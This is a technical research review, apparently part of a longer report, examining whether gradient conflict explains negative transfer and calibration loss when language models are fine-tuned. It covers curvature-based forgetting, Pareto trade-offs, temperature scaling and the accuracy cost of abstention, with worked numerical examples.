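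The same paper also shows why reducing the training loss may not prevent negative transfer. The researchers split a set of clothing images in half and trained a model on the first half, either alone or together with the second. Adding the second half raised accuracy on the first task when its labels were correct and lowered accuracy when they were shuffled. Both effects appeared early, as differences in test accuracy between models with the same training loss, so an optimizer that only lowered the training loss would not have removed them.

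These results weaken the case for gradient conflict as a general explanation of negative transfer. They don't rule it out for targeted fine-tuning, because every experiment kept the affected task in the training mix. None of them tested the situation in the first row of the worked example, where the model follows g1 alone.

### Language models trained in several domains

In 2026, several groups returned to the question with language models trained by reinforcement learning in several domains. Some trained on one domain at a time, which is closer to targeted fine-tuning. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. When they mixed all four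 domains from the start, the final mathematics score was 64.8. Most of the damage therefore occurred only when the later training left out mathematics.

During the mixed training, the cosine similarity between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. The two tasks' gradients opposed each other in some modules and aligned in others, so the conflict was visible only in parts of the network.

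Ding and colleagues then looked for where the domains interfere. They trained a separate model on each domain and listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. The overlap between lists was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, meaning that two lists of 100 neurons would share fewer than about 32. But when they listed the 10% of neurons that were most active while the model worked, mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, or about 68 neurons in 100. They attribute the interference to small changes that training on one domain makes to neurons the other domain also uses.

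They tested this by undoing some of the changes from the question-answering stage without further training. They selected units that both domains used, that the stage had changed a lot, and whose changes opposed those from mathematics training. When limited to 1.3% of units, this recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, whereas undoing changes in randomly chosen units recovered none. A different selection, limited to 9.8% of units, recovered 57%, and question answering lost only 0.13 points. This intervention is better evidence about the cause than a correlation would be. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the 20% recovery was only 1.4 points.

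It's still puzzling that so much damage occurs when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If the opposing and aligned modules cancel out, a small enough step for one domain has no net effect on the other. Curvature could explain the damage, because training takes many steps and the gradient describes only the slope at the starting point. Suppose the loss on mathematics is ½ × c × x², where x is a weight that mathematics training has already brought to its best value, zero. The slope there is zero for any c. But if later training moves x to 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 when c is 1 and by 0.5 when c is 100.

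Ding and colleagues found some support for this. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature along the changes they later undid was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as along random ones. But curvature along the undone changes was negative at two of the four checkpoints they examined, including the end of the question-answering stage, so curvature at individual checkpoints is only a partial explanation. A short period of further mathematics training reversed the damage, raising the score from 57.7 to 66.0 with only small changes in the other domains.

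Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, give conflict a larger role. They found frequent conflicts between the gradients for mathematics and general chat in Llama 3.1 8B. Their remedy applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention block of one layer. Suppose two gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and each number belongs to a different module. The inner product is zero, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing. Modular surgery finds a conflict in the first module, where 2 opposes −1, and removes both numbers. It leaves the second module alone. (With more than one weight in a module, it would usually remove only part of each gradient.)

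Averaged over several kinds of test, modular surgery beat plain mixing by 4.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary PCGrad came within 0.1 points of it on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, so most of the gain came from gradient surgery itself rather than from applying it by module. The modular version's lead over PCGrad was larger, at 2.3 points, when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain on Llama. Their baseline mixed the domains in equal shares. They separately tried shares of 10% and 90%, but did not search widely over weights and learning rates. Xin and colleagues had found that such a search erased similar gains in translation.

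Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, argue that comparing gradients at one point in training misses interference between successive updates. They measure how each update changes the log-probabilities of tokens in the model's responses. If one update makes a token less likely and the next makes it more likely, the second partly cancels the first. They call this backtracking and score it for each token by multiplying the size of the fall by the size of the rise.

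To test the measure, they repeatedly gave Qwen3-4B one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured the damage to mathematics on separate problems. Backtracking had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage. Comparing the gradients at a single point gave correlations of −0.19 for the whole gradient and −0.22 by module. The 95% interval for backtracking runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so it may be only a slightly better predictor. Another limitation is that the test updated only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights.

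Lin and colleagues then trained larger models on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, and included modular surgery among their comparisons. These are the average scores from both papers on a 100-point scale, which are comparable only within a row because the tests differed:

| Model | Study | Plain mixing | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cai and colleagues | 25.9 | 30.2 |
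| Qwen2.5-7B | Cai and colleagues | 40.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Lin and colleagues | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Lin and colleagues | 35.1 | 32.7 |

Modular surgery helped three models but hurt the fourth, Qwen3-8B-Base. The decline came entirely from code, where the score fell from 21.2 to 8.8, while the other three domains improved slightly. Cai and colleagues didn't use code as a separate domain, so their experiments could have missed such a problem.

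Lin and colleagues propose a method that gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages backtracking on that domain's tokens. It had the highest average on both models, with 48.2 on one and 37.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base. But plain mixing with a small KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, reached 37.0 on Qwen3-8B-Base. As in the earlier research on images and translation, a simple baseline performed almost as well as the specialized method.

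The three groups also report different amounts of gradient conflict, though their findings may be compatible. Cai and colleagues report frequent conflict, Ding and colleagues report nearly perpendicular gradients, and Lin and colleagues found that substantial damage can follow even when the gradients agree. The usual definition counts any negative cosine as a conflict, even −0.01, so gradients can conflict often while staying close to perpendicular. The groups also compared different models and pairs of domains. The more important disagreement is over whether conflict within modules causes the damage. The repair experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that it matters, since ignoring this conflict when choosing which changes to undo cut the recovery by about half. Lin and colleagues, however, found that comparing gradients module by module predicted damage no better than comparing whole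 gradients.

### Did any of these studies measure calibration?

The main results in these papers are measures of accuracy, loss, success rate or response quality, and none are measures of calibration or abstention. Jiang and colleagues use a "confidence score discrepancy", but it is one minus the model's average top probability on the test data. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 has a discrepancy of 0.1 whether it is right 90% or 60% of the time.

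Some of the other measures are related to calibration. Xin and colleagues judged their translation models mainly by cross-entropy loss, which penalises unjustified confidence but also rises when a model is merely less accurate. Lin and colleagues tracked token probabilities, which could serve as a measure of confidence, but used them to predict lost performance and didn't compare them with how often the answers were right.

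The most suggestive result comes from Cai and colleagues, who found that training on mathematics usually lowered the entropy of the model's token probabilities and training on chat usually raised it. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics first and chat second, its entropy on the chat data stayed lower than that of a model trained only on chat. Training on mathematics had therefore left the model's probabilities more concentrated in another domain. Whether the model had also become overconfident depends on how often its most probable answers were right, which is hard to check because open-ended chat seldom has a right answer.

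## Do conflicting gradients explain the loss of calibration?

Conflicting gradients probably don't explain the loss of calibration on tasks outside the training. The strongest argument for conflict concerns only the trained task, and its proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed, although training raises it. A better explanation for the damage to other tasks is that fine-tuning moves the weights away from values that suited those tasks, which can do harm even when the gradients don't conflict at the start.

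### The case for conflict

Ma and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average confidence by about 10 percentage points. Earlier researchers had tried to restrain such confidence by adding a calibration term to the reward. RLCR, for example, subtracts from the reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

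Such methods improved calibration but seemed to lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.4% accuracy on five mathematics tests after GRPO and 56.5% after RLCR. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports a larger gap for the same model on science questions, with 74.5% after GRPO and 65.8% after RLCR.

Ma and colleagues explain the loss of calibration with a theorem. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that raises its accuracy points against the gradient that improves its calibration.

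### How the theorem works

The theorem concerns a single problem, to which the model can give many responses. The model gives response y with probability π(y). R(y) is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and φ(y) is the confidence attached to it, from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy A is the average of R over its responses, weighted by π, and its mean confidence C is the average of φ, weighted the same way.

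Training for accuracy makes right responses more probable. The theorem uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, not its weights. If the model can adjust each response separately, a small step of size η changes the probability of response y by

η × π(y) × (R(y) − A)

This changes mean confidence by η × Cov(R, φ). The covariance is positive if right responses tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, so a step towards accuracy also raises confidence. If confidence is already too high, a calibration loss favours lowering it. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore

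−(slope of the calibration loss as C rises) × Cov(R, φ)

which is negative for an overconfident model. In other words, the steepest way to lower mean confidence is to make confident responses rarer, but those responses are right more often. (A real network can't adjust each response separately, because all its responses depend on the same weights, so the formula is only approximate.)

For example, suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, with confidence 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.90, and the covariance between confidence and correctness is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.025. A step of size 0.1 raises mean confidence to 0.9025. The squared gap between mean confidence and the accuracy of 0.5 grows from 0.1600 to 0.1620, so calibration seems to have worsened.

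### What changes when accuracy can move

That calculation compared the new confidence with the old accuracy. The same step raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.525, so the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.3775 and its square from 0.1600 to 0.1425.

Ma and colleagues define the calibration loss by comparing the model's confidence with its current accuracy, both of which depend on the weights. But when they differentiate the loss in their proof, they keep only the confidence term. Their appendix cites an "Assumption 3" for this step but lists only two assumptions.

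If the loss is the squared gap and both quantities can move, the inner product is

2 × (C − A) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

Since R is always 0 or 1, its variance is A × (1 − A). Its covariance with confidence is A × (1 − A) times the difference between the average confidence on right responses and on wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance. They are equal only when confidence is 1 on every right response and 0 on every wrong one, in which case the model isn't overconfident.

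The inner product is therefore positive for every overconfident model that gets the problem right sometimes but not always. In the example it is 2 × 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.025) = 0.18, compared with −0.02 when accuracy is held fixed. Training for accuracy therefore improves calibration, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

A fixed target makes sense in a training method, because a developer can calculate the accuracy first and then train the confidence towards that number. But it leads to the wrong conclusion about whether training for accuracy harms calibration.

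The corrected calculation doesn't guarantee that calibration will improve in practice. It assumes that right and wrong responses keep their typical confidence and only become more or less common. If training raised the confidence on wrong responses from 0.85 to 0.98, the gap could widen, but through a different mechanism from the one in the theorem.

### Did calibration get worse?

The averages that Ma and colleagues report over the five mathematics tests mostly fit the corrected version:

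| Confidence reading | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token-based | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both token-based and stated confidence. PCE, the paper's measure of overconfidence, fell for stated confidence but rose for token-based confidence. That rise is hard to interpret. PCE counts only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. But it is larger in both token-based rows, so either the figures or the published definition must be wrong.

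This makes the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. Ma and colleagues' text attributes the rise to AIME24, as this report did earlier, but the numbers match their average over all five tests. On AIME24 alone, token-based PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505, while accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and average confidence by only 10.

The clearest sign of harm in the table is that AUROC falls on both readings. The theorem doesn't explain this, because it concerns average confidence and not the ranking.

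In a later experiment, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) didn't find even that harm. For *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics three times with each method and measured its stated confidence. After GRPO, ECE had fallen from 0.472 to 0.199 and AUROC had risen from 0.644 to 0.775.

### What separating the rewards does

Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. The reasoning earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The confidence score is penalized more the further it is from a target, which is the average of the success rate across the group of attempts and the result of the current attempt.

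For example, if three of eight attempts succeed, the group's success rate is 0.375. The target confidence is about 0.69 for a correct attempt and 0.19 for a wrong one. A wrong attempt that states a confidence of 0.90 loses about 0.71 points, but the penalty applies only to the tokens of its confidence score.

With DCPO, average accuracy on the five mathematics tests was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On three code tests, DCPO had about the same accuracy as GRPO (51.5% against 51.4%) and a lower ECE (0.175 against 0.287).

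The ablation is good evidence that a combined reward can do harm, but conflict between accuracy and calibration isn't the only possible reason. Suppose two correct attempts state confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. Under RLCR, the first earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the second 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If these two make up the group, GRPO makes the first attempt less probable, including its sound reasoning. Separate rewards avoid this problem because the reasoning in both attempts earns 1.

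RLCR's calibration term usually favours accuracy when a model is overconfident. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 on every attempt, a right attempt loses 0.01 points and a wrong one loses 0.81, which adds to the advantage that right attempts already have.

The gradients could also still conflict after the rewards are separated. Separation stops the calibration reward from acting directly on the reasoning tokens, but both rewards still change the same weights. Ma and colleagues didn't report the inner product of the two gradients with respect to those weights, with or without the separation.

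Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the prompt. The GRPO-trained model's accuracy was 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence score. When it had to give one, as the RLCR-trained model did, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than one point above RLCR's. RLCR was more accurate on three of the five tests and less accurate on the two AIME competitions.

DCPO's advantage was smaller in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.217, no better than GRPO's 0.199, although its AUROC was higher (0.848 against 0.775).

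Other methods improve calibration without separating the objectives in this way. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains for accuracy and calibration together, and matches or exceeds GRPO's accuracy on two Qwen2.5-Math models. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model to predict whether each attempt will succeed, then give extra weight to the attempts it predicted wrongly, without adding a calibration loss.

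At the end of this training, when the model expected an attempt at a science question to succeed, the attempt failed 20.9% of the time, compared with 34.2% without the extra weight. Average accuracy was 65.7% instead of 63.0%. Giving extra weight to random attempts raised accuracy almost as much, to 65.4%, but barely changed the failure rate. Giving extra weight to the surprising attempts therefore seems to have improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

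### Why the theorem doesn't reach unrelated tasks

Both gradients in the theorem come from the same problem. Fine-tuning on film reviews alone includes no loss for legal questions, so an optimizer such as PCGrad would have no second gradient to compare. The developer could provide one by keeping some legal questions, as A-GEM does with examples of earlier tasks.

Training often includes no loss term for calibration, even on the trained task. Fan and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness does not depend on confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes a similar point about preference tuning, where the objective has no term that penalises a difference between the model's reported confidence and the truth. Overconfidence could therefore grow during such training without a competing calibration objective.

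Researchers can still calculate the gradient of a loss that the training doesn't use. If the gradient for film reviews has a negative inner product with the gradient for legal questions, the two tasks conflict, and a small enough training step on film reviews will raise the loss on legal questions. But researchers would have to measure that inner product separately, because the theorem doesn't cover gradients from different prompts.

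In their one argument about other prompts, Ma and colleagues say that training for accuracy leads the model to put all its probability on a single correct response. They argue that because the model's output scores change smoothly with the prompt, it will then be nearly certain on similar prompts too, even where a small change in wording changes the correct answer.

The first step of the argument is too strong because, as they acknowledge in their appendix, a model that divides its probability between two correct solutions earns as much reward as one that always gives the same correct solution. The second step could explain overconfidence on a slightly altered mathematics problem, but not on something as different as a legal question.

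Fan and colleagues provide a limited test of spillover. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code with GRPO and tested it on the other subject:

| Tested on | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.690 |
| Code | Mathematics | 49.5% | 0.315 | 0.721 |
| Mathematics | None | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 |
| Mathematics | Code | 56.4% | 0.335 | 0.734 |

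Calibration improved in both directions. On code, ECE fell by 10 points while accuracy rose by only four, so the model probably also stated lower confidence. This is evidence against a general rule that training for accuracy harms calibration elsewhere. However, the two subjects are fairly similar, since both require reasoning towards an answer that a program can check. The results also cover only stated confidence.

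### How damage can occur without conflict at the start

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ. The resulting change in the loss on another task is approximately

gradient · Δ + ½ × Δᵀ H Δ

where the gradient is that of the other task at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how its loss curves. If the starting weights are already the best for that task, its gradient is zero and only the second term remains.

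*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to a model's honesty, defined as recognising and expressing the limits of its knowledge. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the loss on pretraining text, and writes the second term as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature in that direction.

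As in the earlier example of curvature, suppose the loss on legal questions is 5y², where y is one weight and the model starts at the best value, y = 0. The gradient of this loss is zero there, so no other task's gradient can conflict with it. If training on film reviews moves y to 0.3, the loss on legal questions still rises by 5 × 0.3² = 0.45.

The slope doesn't stay at zero, as we can see by dividing the move into three steps:

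| Move in y | Slope at start of step | Rise predicted from slope | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

From the second step on, the gradients conflict, because raising y lowers the loss on film reviews and increases it on legal questions. If training took 300 smaller steps, the slopes would predict nearly all of the damage, 0.4485 out of 0.45. A researcher who compared gradients halfway through training would therefore find a conflict, but earlier steps would have caused it, and a comparison before training would not show it.

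Watts and colleagues tested whether curvature matters by pretraining small models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding weights where the loss stays low after small changes. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter SAM model on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a normally pretrained model at the same fine-tuning loss.

The researchers also applied SAM late in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. It then lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after they compressed its weights to four bits each. Compression only rounds the weights and involves no gradient from a new task, so conflict between tasks can't explain the damage it causes.

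These experiments measured loss and benchmark performance, not calibration.

The formula also doesn't predict overconfidence in particular. In the example, moving y to −0.3 raises the loss just as much as moving it to 0.3, and one direction might make the model overconfident and the other underconfident. Most of the SFT results above were shifts toward overconfidence, so something else must determine the direction.

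### When the starting model isn't at its best

The account depends on the other task's gradient being close to zero when fine-tuning begins. Long pretraining makes this plausible for the average loss over all the training text, which is the case Watts and colleagues consider. It is less certain for a single task, because the gradients of different tasks can cancel out in the average. If the gradient for one weight is 3 on one task and −3 on another, the average is zero, but any small change in that weight helps one task and harms the other.

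Shi, Wang and colleagues therefore need the stronger assumption that the gradient of the honesty loss is zero. This is especially doubtful for a chat model that preference tuning has already made overconfident. Suppose such a model starts at y = 0.2 in the example, where the loss on legal questions is 0.20. The loss rises to 0.45 if y moves to 0.3, but falls to 0.05 if y moves to 0.1. Fine-tuning on another task could therefore improve calibration by accident, as it probably did in Amharic after training on Arabic dialects.

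The formula also becomes unreliable when the weights move a long way, because the curvature may change along the path.

Even if a model starts at its best on another task, fine-tuning won't necessarily make it much worse at that task. A model has billions of weights, and if only a few directions of change in those weights matter for the other task, a random change will mostly lie outside them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why training might still change the weights in those directions. They study the refusal of harmful requests, not abstention, but the mathematics is similar.

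They argue that the fine-tuning gradient can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then turn towards them as the weights change. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with the fourth power of training time. Doubling a short training run would therefore multiply the damage by about 16.

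Their main experiments tested whether a few directions dominate and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm. These experiments did not test the fourth-power law itself. When they trained all the weights, overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. Overlap did not clearly separate them with LoRA, the method Shihab and colleagues used in the film-review experiment.

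### What gradient measurements show so far

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (*A Step Towards Forgetting*, 2026) measured how much of the damage during training the slopes could predict. They taught three small models to judge film reviews and then to sort news articles by topic, while tracking the loss on film reviews. Most of the large increases they sampled matched the prediction from the slope at the start of the update. This is compatible with the worked example, where conflict appears once the weights have moved.

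The slopes didn't always predict even the direction of the change. Ruscio and colleagues separately measured leakage, the part of the loss that rises when probability moves from the film-review answers to other words. In one run, adding up the slopes over 128 updates predicted that leakage would fall by 0.464, but it rose by 0.136. Curvature within the updates could explain the difference, although it also includes numerical error.

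The conflict came from earlier gradients rather than the current ones. Ruscio and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which combines the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. In all 13 runs that they analysed step by step, the current gradient for news articles tended to reduce leakage, while the stored gradients tended to increase it. Comparing only the two tasks' current gradients would have suggested that the news training was protecting the film-review answers.

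Leakage rose in all 18 runs, but it isn't the same as miscalibration. The models usually became better at choosing between the film-review answers. In 16 runs, the loss calculated only from those answers' relative probabilities fell. The experiment also measured how well the models retained a task they had been trained on, whereas spillover concerns tasks that were never part of the fine-tuning.

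No study seems to have measured the cosine between the gradient of a capability objective and the gradient of a calibration loss on an unrelated task. The closest measurements concern refusals of harmful requests. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals collapsed even after fine-tuning on examples chosen for low gradient conflict, though often less severely.

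## Must a model give up accuracy to keep calibration and abstention?

A model doesn't have to give up accuracy to keep calibration, because a developer can usually make an overconfident model better calibrated without changing any of its answers. Abstention does lose some correct answers, since a model that declines to answer some questions will decline some it would have got right, and fine-tuning can make this loss larger than it needs to be. Many reported trade-offs are based on only two or three ways of training, which is too few to show that no better model was available.

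### What a Pareto front is

Suppose a developer can choose between three versions of a model:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.05 |
| B | 75% | 0.15 |
| C | 70% | 0.20 |

Version C is a poor choice whatever the developer's priorities, because A is just as accurate and better calibrated. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) says that one model dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the results of all such models make up the Pareto front. Here the front consists of the results of A and B.

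The front depends on which models are available. If somebody trains a version D with 75% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05, D dominates both A and B, and the trade-off between them disappears.

A trade-off between tasks may be avoidable even when their gradients oppose each other. Sener and Koltun call a model Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero, as happens when two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Every Pareto optimal model is stationary, but a stationary model may still be worse on some task, and no better on any other, than a model with quite different weights, which small training steps would never reach.

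### What a weighted sum can miss

Scalarization, which minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, can find models on the Pareto front. If every weight is positive, the model with the lowest sum is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. Some points on the front can't be found with any choice of weights, but Sener and Koltun go too far when they write that a weighted sum is valid only when the tasks don't compete.

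For example, suppose three models have losses of (1, 5), (3.5, 3.5) and (5, 1) on two tasks. None dominates another. With equal weights, their average losses are 3, 3.5 and 3, so the balanced model has the highest. Moving weight towards either task lowers the average of one of the outer models further, while the balanced model's stays at 3.5, so no weighting selects it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the general rule that weighted sums reach only the convex parts of the front, and the balanced model is on a non-convex part.

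*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses trade-offs between tasks in a very simple network, with one shared linear layer and a separate linear output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest training loss at once, so there is no trade-off. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity, and minimizing a weighted sum of their losses generally can't reach every balanced solution, whatever the weights. In an experiment with three robot-arm tasks and a single shared unit, 100,000 random sets of weights produced models that clustered around solutions favouring one or two tasks, while two specialized optimizers found balanced ones.

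This limitation may not matter much in practice. A developer who picks one of the two outer models at random for each question gets average losses of (3, 3), which is better than the balanced model's (3.5, 3.5). Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that such randomization always removes the dents. They also don't dispute the translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, in which specialized optimizers achieved nothing that training on a weighted sum had not.

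### Moving along the front or falling short of it

Targeted fine-tuning gives every other task a weight of zero, so the guarantee of Pareto optimality doesn't apply. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.10 on film reviews, but one has a loss of 0.30 on legal questions and the other 0.50. The first dominates the second, but training on film reviews alone treats them as equally good. Training can therefore make a model's legal answers worse without improving its performance on film reviews.

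When calibration gets worse after fine-tuning, papers often fail to distinguish two possible explanations. The model may have moved along the Pareto front, losing calibration in exchange for better performance on the trained task. Or training may have left it short of the front, in which case some other model would be just as good at the trained task and better calibrated.

One better model is enough to show that training fell short. Showing that a model is on the front is much harder, because it means ruling out every alternative. At best, researchers can vary something over a wide range, such as the weight on one loss, and see whether any run beats the others on both measures.

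### Why calibration need not cost accuracy

The simplest way to find a better-calibrated model is to divide all the scores that go into the softmax by one number, the temperature T:

probability of answer i = exp(score of i / T) / sum over all answers of exp(score / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and its top answer is right on 65% of such questions. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.647, 0.167, 0.118 and 0.068. The top answer doesn't change, so accuracy is still 65%, but ECE falls from 0.25 to almost zero.

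If rescaling a model's confidence is allowed, almost any overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) can be lowered without reducing its accuracy. A real trade-off would have to involve something rescaling can't restore, such as the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The developer needs labelled questions to choose a temperature. Fine-tuning may inflate confidence by different amounts on different tasks, so the best temperature for law may make the model underconfident in medicine. The developer should also rescale only the confidence that the model reports, since sampling text at a higher temperature would change the answers.

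Instruction tuning can leave a model both less accurate and less well calibrated. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. Expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the tuned ones. Accuracy also fell in four of the seven pairs, so in those pairs the base model was better on both measures.

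Developers tune models to follow instructions, not to improve their exam scores, so the researchers blended the weights of each base model with those of its tuned version in different proportions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a blend of Llama 3.1 8B that was 70% of the way to the tuned version had 33.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.065, while the tuned version had 29.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.320. The researchers seem to have picked the best blend for each test after seeing the results, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy but not such a large fall in ECE.

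As the tuned model's share grew, the blended Gemma 3 models followed instructions better, but their calibration on MMLU-Pro got worse. The blends lie along a single path between two models, so they can't show that this trade-off is unavoidable. Rescaling the tuned model's confidence might have improved its calibration without affecting how well it followed instructions.

### What abstention costs

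Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 0.5 chance on each of another 50. If its confidence matches those chances, it can answer the first group and abstain on the second. Now suppose fine-tuning flattens its confidence to 0.7 on every question without changing its answers. Its confidence no longer separates the two groups, so if it abstains on half the questions, it can only do so at random.

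| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Answer only the 0.9 group | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Answer a random half | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Abstaining on the harder group avoids 25 errors but also gives up 25 right answers. No training method can avoid that tradeoff unless it makes the model better at answering the questions or predicting its errors. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the first two policies both score 40.

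Lowering the original model's threshold for answering from 0.8 to 0.4 would move it from the second row to the first. The model would stay on the same curve, and raising the threshold again would reverse the change. The flattened model has a worse curve. It can still answer everything, but when it abstains on 50 questions, it gets 10 more wrong and 10 fewer right than the original. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses two, the original model can score 45 − 10 = 35 by abstaining on 50 questions. The flattened model's best score is 70 − 60 = 10, which it gets by answering everything.

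AUROC would reveal this damage, since it falls from 0.74 to 0.50, but ECE would not, because it is zero both before and after the flattening. Researchers therefore have to measure right and wrong answers at several levels of abstention to tell whether fine-tuning has changed a model's threshold or made its curve worse.

### A trade-off measured in one model

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this by training the same model with different values of L, the cost of a wrong answer in the earlier derivation. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 difficult mathematics problems, with the shares in italics calculated from the others:

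| Penalty L | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *88.6%* | 11.4% | near 0 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | *about 6%* |
| 10 | *62.9%* | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and right answers by only one. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by nearly 25, so the model lost about seven right answers for each error it avoided. That tradeoff is still sensible when each error carries a penalty of 10.

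This is much better evidence of a front than a comparison of two recipes, although the runs may not all lie exactly on it. Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under each of five penalties, and the model trained with the matching penalty came first in only three cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty gives only one point on the curve, so a different balance requires another training run.

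A heavier penalty for wrong answers can also leave a model well short of the best achievable trade-off. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle, which earns 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 per puzzle when scored with the 20-point penalty, so training with the heavier penalty had missed a better solution.

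*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a likely explanation. If a model answers with probability p, the training signal that adjusts this choice is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Once early mistakes have led the model to answer rarely, the reward can barely make it answer more often. The KL penalty's effect weakens for the same reason.

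Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models available in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%.

### Training a model to abstain

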